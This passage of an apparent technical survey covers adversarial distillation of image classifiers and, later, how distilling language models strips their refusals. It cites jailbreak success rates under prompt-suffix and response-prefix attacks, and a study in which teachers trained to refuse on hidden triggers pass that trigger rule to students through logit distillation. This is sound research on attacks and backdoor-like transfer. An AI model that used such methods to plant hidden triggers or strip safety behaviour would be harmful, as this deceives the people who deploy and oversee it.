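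A later paper by Lee and Chung, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, contains an even cleaner comparison. They trained one ResNet-18 adversarially for 200 epochs and saved two checkpoints, one at its peak robust test accuracy and one at the end, after robust overfitting had set in. They then used each checkpoint to teach a new ResNet-18. The peak checkpoint suppressed robust overfitting in its student, while the final one made it worse. The teachers had the same architecture, data and training run, so something in their outputs must have caused the difference.

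### From confident labels to robust overfitting

Lee and Chung looked first at how certain each teacher was about attacked images. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k ,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and about 2.30 when ten classes are equally likely. The soft label from the cat photograph (0.72 cat, 0.20 fox, 0.06 dog, 0.02 rabbit) has an entropy of 0.81. If the teacher had instead given 0.997 to cat and 0.001 to each of the others, the entropy would be 0.02, and the student would learn hardly anything beyond the true label.

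They attacked the students with PGD on training images and gave the attacked images to the teachers. The Bartoldson and Gowal teachers were nearly certain about most of these images, while the Chen and Rebuffi teachers' uncertainty varied widely. A highly robust network may be certain because an attack designed for a different, weaker network barely affects it. Uncertain labels were still usually correct. Even on the fifth of the images where the Gowal teacher was least certain, it classified 97.06% correctly under attack.

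Confident labels went with unstable students. Imagine training the same student many times on different samples of data. For one test image with true label $y$, let $\hat{y}$ be a student's prediction under attack and $\bar{y}$ the normalised geometric mean of these predictions over all the training runs. The expected loss under attack then splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y, \hat{y})\big] = H(y) + \mathrm{KL}(y \,\|\, \bar{y}) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar{y} \,\|\, \hat{y})\big] .$$

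The first part is uncertainty in the label, and the second is the error of the average prediction. The third, which Lee and Chung call adversarial variance, measures how much individual students' predictions vary around that average. A high value means that a student's behaviour under attack depends heavily on which images it was trained on. They estimated it by randomly splitting the CIFAR-10 training set in half, training a student on each half and comparing the two students, then repeating this with another random split.

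| Teacher | Adversarial variance | Fall in student's PGD accuracy from its peak |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | 0.0059 | 0.15 points |
| Rebuffi | 0.0267 | 0.20 points |
| Bartoldson | 0.0834 | 5.44 points |
| Gowal | 0.3058 | 7.01 points |

The last column measures robust overfitting. Students typically peaked soon after epoch 100, when the learning rate drops. The ranking by variance is the same as the ranking by overfitting, and it stayed the same when Lee and Chung used more splits or more repetitions.

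Four teachers can differ in many ways, so they also ran a test with only one. They mixed the true label into the Rebuffi teacher's soft labels in increasing proportions:

$$t_\alpha(x) = (1-\alpha)\, p_T(x) + \alpha\, y .$$

Adversarial variance rose steadily with $\alpha$, and robust overfitting tended to rise with it. This is better evidence of causation than the comparison between teachers, because only label confidence changed. It also fits the earlier finding that true labels reduce a student's robustness.

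Overfitting accounts for only part of the difference between good and poor teachers. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung distilled two further teachers, a Gowal WideResNet-70-16 and a Chen WideResNet-34-20, with five methods each. At the end of training, the Gowal teacher's students averaged 42.46% under 20-step PGD and the Chen teacher's students averaged 54.97%, a gap of 12.5 points. Adding back the accuracy each group had lost since its peak raises the averages to 49.69% and 55.50% and narrows the gap to 5.8 points. Early stopping would therefore have closed about half the gap.

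### Attacks that carry over to the teacher

A teacher can be very confident about an image that fools the student because the attack may change only features that the teacher doesn't use. In the toy example, the teacher is $2x_1$ and the student is $2x_1 + 20x_2$, so an attack through $x_2$ fools the student without changing the teacher's output.

Lee and Chung turned this into a measurement. Let $\delta_S$ be the perturbation that an attack finds against the student, and $\delta_T$ the one it finds against the teacher. A training image counts as a transferable adversarial sample if

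$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x+\delta_S) \,\|\, p_T(x)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x+\delta_S) \,\|\, p_T(x+\delta_T)\big) .$$

A sample is transferable if the student's attack leaves the teacher's output closer to its output under the teacher's own attack than to its original output. The attack need not change the teacher's prediction. Suppose a teacher that classifies photographs as cat or fox gives cat 95% on the original photograph and 55% under its own attack. If the student's attack lowers that probability to 70%, the divergence is 0.32 from the original output and 0.05 from the output under the teacher's own attack, so the sample is transferable even though the teacher still predicts cat. If the student's attack lowers it only to 93%, the sample is not transferable.

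The share of transferable samples was 98.1% for the Chen teacher and 67.7% for the Rebuffi teacher, but 19.9% for the Bartoldson teacher and 14.9% for the Gowal teacher. Across all 15 teachers, this share has a correlation of about 0.90 with the RSLAD student's robust accuracy, calculated from Lee and Chung's figures. The teacher's own robust accuracy has a correlation of about −0.2 with the student's, and the teacher's number of weights has a correlation of about 0.1, so neither predicts the student's robust accuracy well.

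Lee and Chung also report a correlation of 0.940 from another experiment, where they kept the Gowal teacher and varied the strength of the training attack. Stronger attacks raised both the share of transferable samples and the student's robustness. But a stronger training attack can improve robustness for other reasons, so this correlation is weaker evidence about teachers than its size suggests.

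A high correlation also doesn't establish the direction of influence. Lee and Chung measured transfer with attacks on students that the same teacher had trained, so the share partly reflects how the training went. They tried to isolate the share's effect by training a student from the Bartoldson teacher on all 50,000 images for 90 epochs, then continuing the training on only some of those images.

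| Images used after epoch 90 | Number | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 84.28% | 44.42% |
| Transferable only | 4,839 | 80.70% | 44.00% |
| Non-transferable only | 45,161 | 83.93% | 43.05% |

Training on fewer than a tenth of the images made the student almost as robust as training on the full set, and more robust than training on the other nine-tenths. The non-transferable images also produced higher adversarial variance and greater robust overfitting. But the three robust accuracies are within 1.4 points of one another, and the differences between teachers are much larger, so sorting the images this way does little to fix the problem.

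### Giving uncertain images more weight

Discarding images wastes data, so Lee and Chung's method keeps them all and changes how much each one counts. Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD) minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big(p_T(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\, L_{\mathrm{AD}}(x_i, \delta_i) ,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the attack on the student and $L_{\mathrm{AD}}$ is the loss of an existing adversarial distillation method. An attacked image on which the teacher is certain has almost no weight. Checking directly whether each attack transfers would require a second attack, on the teacher, for every image. Entropy serves as a substitute because the training program already has the teacher's output. It is a rough one. Given a random transferable image and a random non-transferable one, entropy ranks them correctly about 77% of the time.

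Lee and Chung built SAAD on AdaAD with IGDM added. This combination had scored highest of the earlier methods with each teacher in the table below.

| Teacher | Student | TRADES, no teacher | AdaAD with IGDM | SAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson | ResNet-18 | 46.46% | 44.94% | 50.34% |
| Gowal | ResNet-18 | 46.46% | 44.76% | 50.35% |
| Bartoldson | MobileNetV2 | 46.50% | 43.57% | 49.88% |
| Gowal | MobileNetV2 | 46.50% | 44.83% | 48.29% |
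| Chen (WideResNet-34-20) | ResNet-18 | 46.46% | 52.55% | 52.69% |

With the Bartoldson and Gowal teachers, students did worse than TRADES without SAAD and about two to four points better with it. For the Bartoldson teacher, replacing RSLAD with SAAD more than halved adversarial variance, to 0.0385, and reduced the drop from peak accuracy from 5.44 points to 0.93. SAAD also raised robust accuracy from 24.81% to 27.58% on CIFAR-100 and from 22.52% to 23.42% on Tiny-ImageNet. It makes almost no difference with a teacher that already works well.

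The reweighting explains only part of SAAD's advantage. SAAD also averages the student's weights over the later epochs, a known remedy for robust overfitting, and the methods in the table's fourth column did not. When Lee and Chung gave every method the same averaging, AdaAD with IGDM rose to 48.18% robust accuracy with the Gowal teacher, and SAAD's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 2.2. SAAD's clean accuracy was then 83.69%, compared with 86.09% for AdaAD with IGDM. A variant called SAAD-C adds clean distillation, mainly on the images where the teacher is certain. It reached 86.39% clean and 49.72% robust accuracy, which is 1.5 points more robust than AdaAD with IGDM at similar clean accuracy. This result is sensitive to the weight of the clean term, since raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered robust accuracy to 42.65%.

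Changing the teacher helps more than correcting for a poor one. Plain AdaAD with the Chen WideResNet-34-10 as teacher produced a ResNet-18 with 53.24% robust accuracy, almost three percentage points more than SAAD achieved with the Bartoldson teacher. The Bartoldson network is far more robust and has eight times as many weights, but its extra robustness did not transfer to the student.

### Images a small network cannot learn robustly

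Transfer describes which teachers fail but doesn't explain why confident labels do harm. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* traces the harm to particular training images. For each student architecture, Lee and Chung used ten random seeds to train ten networks with PGD adversarial training, ten with TRADES, and ten with ARD from each of the four teachers, for a total of 60. They took each network's checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy and attacked it on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with 10-step PGD. The "robustly unlearnable set" consists of the images that all 60 networks misclassified under this attack.

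| Architecture | Unlearnable images | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 18.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 3.4% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 3.1% |

The larger networks fail on far fewer images. Lee and Chung conclude that these images are not simply corrupted or mislabelled. On their reading, the images contain features that hold up under attack but that a small network can't represent.

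The counts for individual methods complicate that conclusion. With a WideResNet-34-10, PGD adversarial training left 2,608 images unlearnable, while ARD from the Chen teacher left 9,682. That is nearly as many as the 10,464 for a ResNet-18 with the same teacher, so the architecture makes little difference here, and what the large network fits depends mainly on the labels. Large networks also memorise more easily, so the small unlearnable sets in the table could partly reflect memorisation that began before the peak.

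Memorisation is easier to establish for the ResNet-18. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of its 5,217 unlearnable images, left the other labels correct and ran PGD adversarial training. The network reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on the images with shuffled labels, which it could only have done by memorising them. Its robust test accuracy followed the same course as with correct labels, including the late decline. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images greatly reduced test accuracy. The correct labels of the unlearnable images therefore evidently contributed almost nothing to generalisation.

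From peak robustness to the end of PGD adversarial training, 10.21% of test images went from correct to incorrect under a 20-step attack, and only 3.30% went the other way. Without an attack, the final network still classified more than 95% of the newly misclassified images correctly, but with a much smaller margin.

### A model with two kinds of teacher

To explain how memorising some images can shrink the margin on others, Lee and Chung analysed a network simple enough for proofs. The task has two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input consists of several patches of $d$ numbers, one containing a signal and the rest random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_n$. In most training inputs the signal is $\alpha y u$, a fixed direction $u$ with strength $\alpha$ and a sign that gives the label. In a few inputs it is $\alpha y v$, where $v$ is a direction at right angles to $u$. The student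 is a two-layer network whose output simplifies to

$$f_S(X) = \sum_{r} \sum_{p} \langle w_r, x_p \rangle^3 ,$$

a sum over its weight vectors $w_r$ and the input's patches $x_p$. The model keeps every $w_r$ at right angles to $v$, so the student can't detect $v$, and inputs that rely on it are unlearnable.

Both teachers are confident and correct on learnable inputs. On unlearnable inputs, the "good" teacher gives each class a probability of one half, while the "bad" teacher can use $v$, so it is confident and correct there too. "Good" and "bad" refer only to how well a teacher suits this student, since the bad teacher is the more capable network.

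For one training input, let $q$ be the teacher's probability for the correct class and $s$ the student's on the attacked input. The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's score for the correct class is simply

$$s - q .$$

Early in training, the student learns $u$ under either teacher. As it becomes confident on learnable inputs, $s$ approaches $q$ and those inputs stop changing the weights. On an unlearnable input, the student can use only noise, so its score starts near zero and $s$ is about one half. The good teacher's $q$ is also one half, so the gradient is close to zero and the input barely changes the weights. The bad teacher's $q$ is close to 1, so the gradient is about −1/2 and every training step pushes the student's score up. Because the student can't use $v$, it can raise the score only by aligning its weights with the noise in that input. True labels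 set $q$ to exactly 1, so adversarial training without a teacher has the same effect.

An attacker can exploit the student's memorised noise on every other input. Suppose a weight vector has learned to respond to one noise patch with a value of 1. Each of its $d$ entries may be only around $1/(\sigma_n d)$, but an attacker can shift all $d$ coordinates of a patch by $\epsilon$ at once, which changes the response by roughly $0.8\,\epsilon/\sigma_n$. The student's response to the real signal is also of order 1, so if $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sigma_n$, the attacker can override the signal while barely changing it, as with the $20x_2$ term in the toy classifier.

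Lee and Chung's main theorem makes this precise. With high probability the student learns $u$ under both teachers. Its error under attack on new learnable inputs tends to zero with the good teacher, but with the bad teacher it is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}$ minus a quantity that tends to zero, which is essentially no better than guessing. Lee and Chung also prove that adversarial training without a teacher succeeds if every training input is learnable and fails if a few are not.

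### Conditions and idealisations

The proofs require the following, for $N$ training inputs and up to constants and logarithmic factors:

- The dimension $d$ is at least of order $N^2$.
- The perturbation limit lies between the noise and the signal, $\sigma_n < \epsilon < \alpha$.
- The number of unlearnable inputs is at least a constant and at most of order $\log d$.
- The score of a confident teacher is at least of order $d$.
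- The initial weights and learning rate are small, and training lasts long enough for the student to memorise noise. (The guarantee for the good teacher also has an end point, which comes later than the time at which the bad teacher's student has memorised noise.)

CIFAR-10 does not come close to meeting these conditions. It has 3,072 values per image and 50,000 training images, so $N^2$ is 2.5 billion, and a ResNet-18 has thousands of unlearnable images where the theorem allows only a handful. The conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. Lee and Chung got the predicted pattern in a simulation that also falls well short of them, with $d = 100$, $N = 200$ and a teacher score of 10. Robust accuracy with the bad teacher reached 100% in training but collapsed on test data, where it stayed high with the good teacher.

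Two simplifications matter more than the sizes. The model assumes that the student cannot use $v$ at all, whereas real networks can presumably use a feature to varying degrees. It also lets the attacker change only the signal patch during training, but any patch at test time. Lee and Chung argue that a failure in such a simplified setting must come from the teacher's labels, but the restriction on the attacker also means that the student never trains on the perturbations that later fool it. Real adversarial distillation includes such perturbations and would penalise at least some of the memorised noise. The theorem shows that confident labels can cause robust overfitting in this way, but the case that they do so in practice rests on experiments with real images.

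In one such experiment, Lee and Chung built CIFAR-10 training sets in which unlearnable images replaced between 0% and 20% of the learnable ones. As the proportion grew, robust test accuracy fell for a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher and for one distilled from the Gowal teacher, but it remained stable even at 20% for one distilled from the Chen teacher. The Chen teacher's student also stayed below 100% robust accuracy on the training set, as one would expect if it was not fitting the unlearnable images.

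Another experiment varied the perturbation limit. Smaller perturbations are easier to resist, so a lower limit should make fewer images unlearnable and the choice of teacher less important. The table gives the size of the unlearnable set for a ResNet-18 and the accuracy of its distilled versions on attacked test images. The number beside each teacher is its average entropy on unlearnable images.

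| Limit | Unlearnable images | Chen (1.906) | Rebuffi (1.582) | Bartoldson (0.872) | Gowal (0.198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 81.42% | 79.89% | 79.46% |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 71.13% | 66.70% | 65.47% |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 62.12% | 55.05% | 52.34% |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 53.48% | 44.39% | 41.85% |

At 2/255 the unlearnable set has almost disappeared and the four students are within two points of one another, but at 8/255 they are nearly 14 points apart. From 4/255 upwards, the students rank in exactly the order of their teachers' entropy. This is some of the strongest evidence for the account, because ranking them by their teachers' robustness would give a quite different order.

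### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

The theory suggests a test that a developer can run before distilling anything. Training 60 networks to find the unlearnable images would defeat the purpose, so Lee and Chung use a shortcut:

1. Train one network of the student's architecture with PGD adversarial training, and keep the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy.
2. Attack the training images with 10-step PGD against that checkpoint, and collect the images it gets wrong.
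3. Run each candidate teacher on the attacked versions of those images, and average the entropy of its outputs.
4. Choose the teacher with the highest average.

Only the first step is slow, and a developer needs to do it once for each student architecture. Testing each candidate teacher then requires no training or attacks. Lee and Chung applied the test to 19 RobustBench teachers and found a correlation above 0.9 between a teacher's entropy and its student's robust accuracy. The result was similar when they used TRADES to train the reference network. The teachers' clean and robust accuracy, which people usually use to rank them, had little or no predictive value.

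The test would have distinguished between the two teachers that Lee and Chung distilled with five methods each, the Gowal WideResNet-70-16 and the Chen WideResNet-34-20. The Gowal network has higher robust accuracy (66.10% against 57.71%) but much lower entropy on unlearnable images (0.059 against 1.882).

| Method | Student of the Gowal teacher | Student of the Chen teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% |
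| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% |

The weakest method with the Chen teacher beats the strongest with the Gowal teacher by almost five points. Much of the work on adversarial distillation has gone into refining the loss, but the choice of teacher makes a larger difference here. With either teacher, the methods differ by 4 to 6 points, while switching from the Gowal teacher to the Chen teacher adds about 8 to 12.

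High entropy is useful only in a teacher that is already robust. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability on every image would have the highest possible entropy but teach the student nothing. Lee and Chung avoided this problem by considering only teachers more robust than the student could become through adversarial training alone. The entropy also has to be high on the right images. Zi and colleagues tried RSLAD with label smoothing, which spreads the same amount of probability from the true class over the others for every image. Their ResNet-18 ended training at 43.92% robust accuracy with label smoothing, 42.08% with soft labels from a non-robust teacher, and 51.32% with soft labels from a robust teacher.

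Lee and Chung have not explained why some robust networks become so certain on these images and others do not. Several of the 19 teachers come from the same research groups, so they are not 19 independent tests. The correlation was measured only on CIFAR-10, though Lee and Chung also found unlearnable images in CIFAR-100 (6,867 for a ResNet-18) and Tiny-ImageNet (25,391 of 100,000 for a similar network).

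## Refusals after language models are distilled on ordinary data

A student image classifier usually starts distillation from random weights, so any robustness it ends up with must come from the training. A student language model is usually already a trained assistant that refuses some requests. During distillation, it can lose those refusals, acquire the teacher's, or both. Studies often report only the student's attack success rate after training, which doesn't separate the two effects.

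Suppose a student gives unsafe answers to 10% of harmful prompts before distillation and 30% afterwards, while its teacher does so for 2%. The student has lost refusals, but it may still have gained something from the teacher, since the same training without a teacher might have raised its rate to 50%. Few studies measure both effects. Researchers can measure the loss by comparing a student with itself before training, but to measure what it acquired from the teacher, they need to train copies of one student on the same prompts, with teachers that differ only in how they refuse.

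### Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek has released several smaller models trained on text from its reasoning model R1, including R1's written-out reasoning. This is sequence distillation aimed at reasoning ability. Li and colleagues tested five of these students and the original models DeepSeek had trained to make them. They counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was unsafe. They used plain harmful requests and two kinds of attack. A prompt suffix attack adds text encouraging compliance to the end of the user's prompt, and a response prefix attack puts such text at the start of the model's response.

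The largest loss was in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On AdvBench, a set of plain harmful requests, the prompt suffix attack succeeded against it 7.9% of the time before distillation and 58.6% after. Two other students, based on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, resisted this attack better than before, and the remaining two improved little.

Li and colleagues give separate figures for Qwen3-8B's reasoning and its answers. The table shows the share of unsafe output on SORRY-Bench, another collection of harmful requests, under the stronger version of each attack.

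| Attack | Model | Unsafe reasoning | Unsafe answer | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt suffix | Qwen3-8B | 8.15% | 12.55% | 16.07% |
| Prompt suffix | Distilled from R1 | 3.66% | 7.48% | 9.04% |
| Response prefix | Qwen3-8B | 28.25% | 17.81% | 36.49% |
| Response prefix | Distilled from R1 | 29.67% | 22.47% | 37.25% |

Distillation nearly halved the success rate of the first attack. It left the second attack's overall success rate almost unchanged, but unsafe final answers became more common. If a team tested this student with only one of the attacks, its conclusion about whether distillation had made the student safer could depend on which attack it chose.

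Li and colleagues conclude that simple distillation of reasoning causes "a systematic degradation of safety alignment", but their results for individual students are more mixed. Some students, including those based on Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, started from base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no instruction tuning. Base models have few refusals to lose, so comparing them before and after distillation reveals little about whether distillation preserves refusals. The Llama model is the clearest case of loss, but there is no copy of it trained on a similar amount of other text, so the cause could be R1's influence or just extensive further training. Li and colleagues did not test R1 itself, so it is unclear whether the students became more like it.

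### Harmless training data and chat formatting

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of refusals under more controlled conditions. They distilled three larger assistants into smaller ones from the same families: Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-9B into Gemma-2-2B, and Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-3B. All three students refused most harmful requests before distillation. The training data were 11,435 examples from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions with reference answers. The training objective gave equal weight to fitting those answers and to matching the teacher's token probabilities.

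Assistants normally receive text in a chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The experiment trained one set of students on examples in this template and another set on the same content as plain text. The main tests used the template for every student, as in deployment.

The next table gives attack success rates. SORRY-Bench here consists of plain harmful requests, while HarmBench covers 320 harmful behaviours, each phrased in five ways by another language model. The last column is for students trained only on the reference answers, with no teacher.

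| Student | Benchmark | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format | No teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.04% | 19.18% | 51.36% | 53.18% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.56% | 14.25% | 19.56% | 13.25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.72% | 27.36% | 30.86% | 28.71% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.18% | 29.81% | 39.75% | 22.50% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.29% | 34.93% | 40.99% | 41.67% |
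| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.69% | 17.81% | 30.81% | 31.94% |

Training on harmless instructions in the chat format made every student less safe on both benchmarks. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench more than tripled to 51.36%, while the rate for the student trained on plain text was 19.18%.

The last column suggests that much of this loss has little to do with distillation. Gemma reached 53.18% on SORRY-Bench without a teacher, and Qwen's figures with and without one differ by only about a point. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data reduces refusals with or without a teacher. The teacher seems to matter more on HarmBench, where it adds 17 points to Llama's rate and 6 to Gemma's.

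Some of the no-teacher results for the study's other two benchmarks appear to be in the wrong units. On AdvBench, the study lists Llama's rate of unsafe answers as 0.04% after fine-tuning in the chat format, down from 2.98%. But each AdvBench figure is an average of two runs over 520 prompts, so a single unsafe answer would give about 0.1%. The entry is almost certainly a fraction, meaning 4%, in which case the rate rose by about one point instead of falling by nearly three. Several other entries for Llama and Gemma have the same problem. The study also gives two SORRY-Bench rates for Gemma fine-tuned on plain text, 28.71% and 17.80%. The first matches Llama's rate in the chat format, so it may be a copying error.

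Plain-text training protected refusals but sacrificed some usefulness. Budathoki and colleagues measured how closely students' answers to ordinary instructions overlapped with reference answers. Gemma's score rose from 22.35 to 30.18 with chat-format training but only to 23.63 with plain text. An equal mix of the two formats raised it to 29.60, nearly the full gain, with a SORRY-Bench rate of 38.94%.

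The students trained on plain text had also lost more of their refusal behavior than the main tests measured. When Budathoki and colleagues posed the harmful requests as plain text, the original Gemma complied with 19.92% of SORRY-Bench, the student trained on plain text with 40.99% and the student trained in the chat format with 71.51%. On HarmBench, the plain-text student complied most often of the three, at 34.81%. Much of the damage from plain-text training thus appears when requests are also in plain text, and a developer who tests only the deployed format would miss it. Budathoki and colleagues suggest training without the chat template and deploying with it, but that offers little protection if users can bypass the template, as anyone running an open-weight model can.

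### Is the student's format the main cause?

Budathoki and colleagues argue that the student's training format is the main cause of the loss. They tested this by giving the teacher and student the same examples in different formats.

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Plain text | 19.18% | 14.25% | 27.36% | 29.81% |
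| Plain text | Chat | 16.90% | 12.50% | 26.36% | 11.44% |
| Chat | Plain text | 18.33% | 12.75% | 28.33% | 13.44% |
| Chat | Chat | 51.36% | 19.56% | 30.86% | 39.75% |

Large losses of refusals occur only when the teacher's and student's formats match, and for Llama on HarmBench that includes the case where both are plain text. With a plain-text teacher, switching the Gemma student to the chat format lowered its SORRY-Bench rate by one point. With a chat-format teacher, the same switch raised it by 34 points. Switching the teacher's format has almost exactly the same pattern of effects. These results are evidence against the student's format being the main cause, since a student trained in the chat format should then lose many refusals whatever format the teacher saw.

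Students with mismatched formats may have learned less overall. Half of their loss still rewarded fitting the reference answers, and training on those answers alone in the chat format had taken Gemma to 53.18%. With a plain-text teacher, the student ended at 18.33%, so the teacher evidently limited the effect of that training. The teacher might have preserved the student's refusals in particular, or its signal might have been so confusing that the student learned little. Usefulness scores would distinguish these cases, but Budathoki and colleagues report none for the mismatched runs.

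Llama's 29.81% may be an accident of one run. When Budathoki and colleagues replaced the usual KL divergence with each of two alternatives, the plain-text Llama student scored 12.56% and 12.50% on HarmBench, close to its original 12.18%. The effect of the chat format is better established because it appeared with both alternatives too. In the chat format, Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was 41.29% with one alternative and 38.11% with the other, compared with about 19% for plain text.

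Budathoki and colleagues also fine-tuned the teachers before distillation, which makes the students' results harder to interpret. Fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B in the chat format raised its compliance rate on SORRY-Bench from 12.05% to 46.36%, while fine-tuning it on plain text left the rate at 12.58%. If the teacher in the chat-format runs had been fine-tuned in that format, its student was imitating a model that already complied with almost half of the harmful requests, and some of the student's apparent loss of refusals may have come from the teacher. The no-teacher result shows that Gemma could have lost as much without the teacher's influence, but it does not rule out that influence.

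The students' internal activations are consistent with chat-format training changing something related to refusal. Budathoki and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. After plain-text distillation, Gemma's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original, where 1 means no change. After chat-format distillation, the similarity was 0.53 and the separation between harmful and harmless prompts had halved. In a small test on 40 harmful prompts, adding the original direction back to the plain-text students lowered their unsafe rates, Gemma's from 7.5% to zero. However, Llama's loss on HarmBench did not show up in these measurements. The plain-text Llama student had a similarity of 0.97 and a slightly wider separation than the original model, which is another reason to doubt the 29.81%.

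### A teacher that refuses only on a trigger

One way to test whether a student can acquire a teacher's refusals is to choose a refusal that the student would never learn by itself. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer ordinary requests normally but refuse them whenever the prompt contained a trigger. The four triggers were a rare word, two arbitrary five-digit numbers, and a combination of three common words. The teachers refused 98.5% to 100% of prompts with a trigger and about 2% to 6% of prompts without one.

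They then distilled each teacher into a student of the same size and a smaller one, using 3,000 ordinary Dolly questions. Some students trained on the teacher's written answers (sequence distillation), and others matched its probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position (logit distillation). Both methods used the same questions, and no training example taught the students to refuse when a trigger appeared. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that students refused.

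| Student | Before, common-word trigger | Sequence distillation, common-word trigger | Logit distillation, common-word trigger | Logit distillation, other three triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% | 10.5–17.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 6.5–11.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% | 41.5–46.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 17.0–27.0% |

Students trained on the teacher's text (sequence distillation) refused about as rarely as they had before, with an average refusal rate of 1.31% across all four triggers and all four students. The average was 31.03% for students trained on the teacher's probabilities (logit distillation). These students refused between 19.0% and 85.5% of prompts with the common-word trigger, but the range was much lower for the other triggers, so the best-known figures from this experiment overstate what logit distillation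 usually transferred.

The common words had an advantage because Mansurov and colleagues chose them from words frequent in the distillation data, although the complete trigger was absent. A teacher trained to refuse when it sees all three words might be very slightly more likely to refuse when it sees one, and a student trained to match its probabilities would learn that tendency.

The students learned to refuse in their own words rather than with the fixed sentence that the teachers had learned, so an automatic search for that sentence found no transfer. A language-model judge did detect the refusals, and its labels matched human labels on 98% of a 50-response sample. Some students invented a reason for refusing. When one was asked for the best countries to visit, with the number 19152 inserted as the trigger, it replied that the year seemed to be a mistake. A developer could easily mistake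 such a reply for ordinary input checking.

Sequence distillation may have transferred a weak tendency to refuse. Mansurov and colleagues measured how likely each student was to produce the teacher's refusal sentence on triggered prompts. Calculated from their averages, the typical probability per token for Gemma-4B was about 4% before training, 25% after sequence distillation and 56% after logit distillation. The rise to 25% was too small to change what the student wrote. Some of the rise might also come from training on Dolly answers in general, since this part of the study had no control students distilled from an unmodified teacher.

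Most of these results come from single training runs, but the gap between the two methods is too large and consistent for variation between runs to explain it. Sequence distillation does not always do worse, however. Mansurov and colleagues also fine-tuned teachers on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and distilled them on Dolly questions. Training on the teachers' text raised students' GPQA scores by 4.81 points on average, the same as training on their probabilities. That is only about ten of the 198 test questions, but a control student gained nothing from an ordinary teacher's text, while the same student gained five points from the GPQA-trained teacher. Sampled text can transfer knowledge that affects many of a teacher's answers, but it mostly fails to transfer a rule that applies only to rare prompts.

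### Why sampled text carries so little of a rare behaviour

A calculation for a single token shows how the two methods differ. At some position in an answer, let $q$ be the teacher's probability for the first word of a refusal and $s$ the student's. In logit distillation, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's score for that word is $s-q$, as it is for an image classifier. In sequence distillation, the target is one word drawn from the teacher's probabilities. With probability $q$ the draw is the refusal word and the gradient is $s-1$. Otherwise the gradient is $s$. The average is

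$$q(s-1) + (1-q)s = s-q .$$

Given the same preceding text, the two methods therefore provide the same signal on average, but sequence distillation adds sampling noise. The noise matters most when $q$ is small. Suppose a teacher's hidden rule raises $q$ from practically zero to 0.001 on 300 of the training prompts. With one answer per prompt, the expected number of sampled refusals is 0.3, and the text has a 74% chance of containing none. A student trained on text without refusals learns to reduce $s$ towards zero, whereas logit distillation gives the student the target 0.001 on all 300 prompts.

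For distillation in general, *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) finds that training on a single response per prompt makes a student's outputs less varied than they should be, while separately trained students still differ considerably from one another. Averaging $k$ teacher responses makes the noise proportional to $1/k$. If the teacher refuses a prompt with a probability of one in a thousand, a developer would need about a thousand responses to that prompt to see one refusal on average.

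More samples help only if the rule affects the teacher's behaviour on ordinary prompts at least slightly. If the teacher's probabilities on those prompts were exactly those of an unmodified model, neither method could transmit the rule, just as the toy classifier's student could learn nothing about $x_2$ from points where $x_2$ is zero. Logit distillation succeeded, which implies that learning the trigger had also changed the teacher's probabilities on ordinary prompts. In one case, Mansurov and colleagues used logit distillation on only number sequences, and Gemma-4B's refusals under a numerical trigger rose from 5.5% to 35.0%.

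A student that starts from the same weights as its teacher's original model can match such small changes particularly easily by changing its own weights in a similar way, and it could acquire the trigger rule in the process. This may be why the same-size students, which started from those weights, acquired more than the smaller ones (69.0% against 19.0% for Qwen, and 85.5% against 56.5% for Gemma). The smaller students also had less capacity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights.

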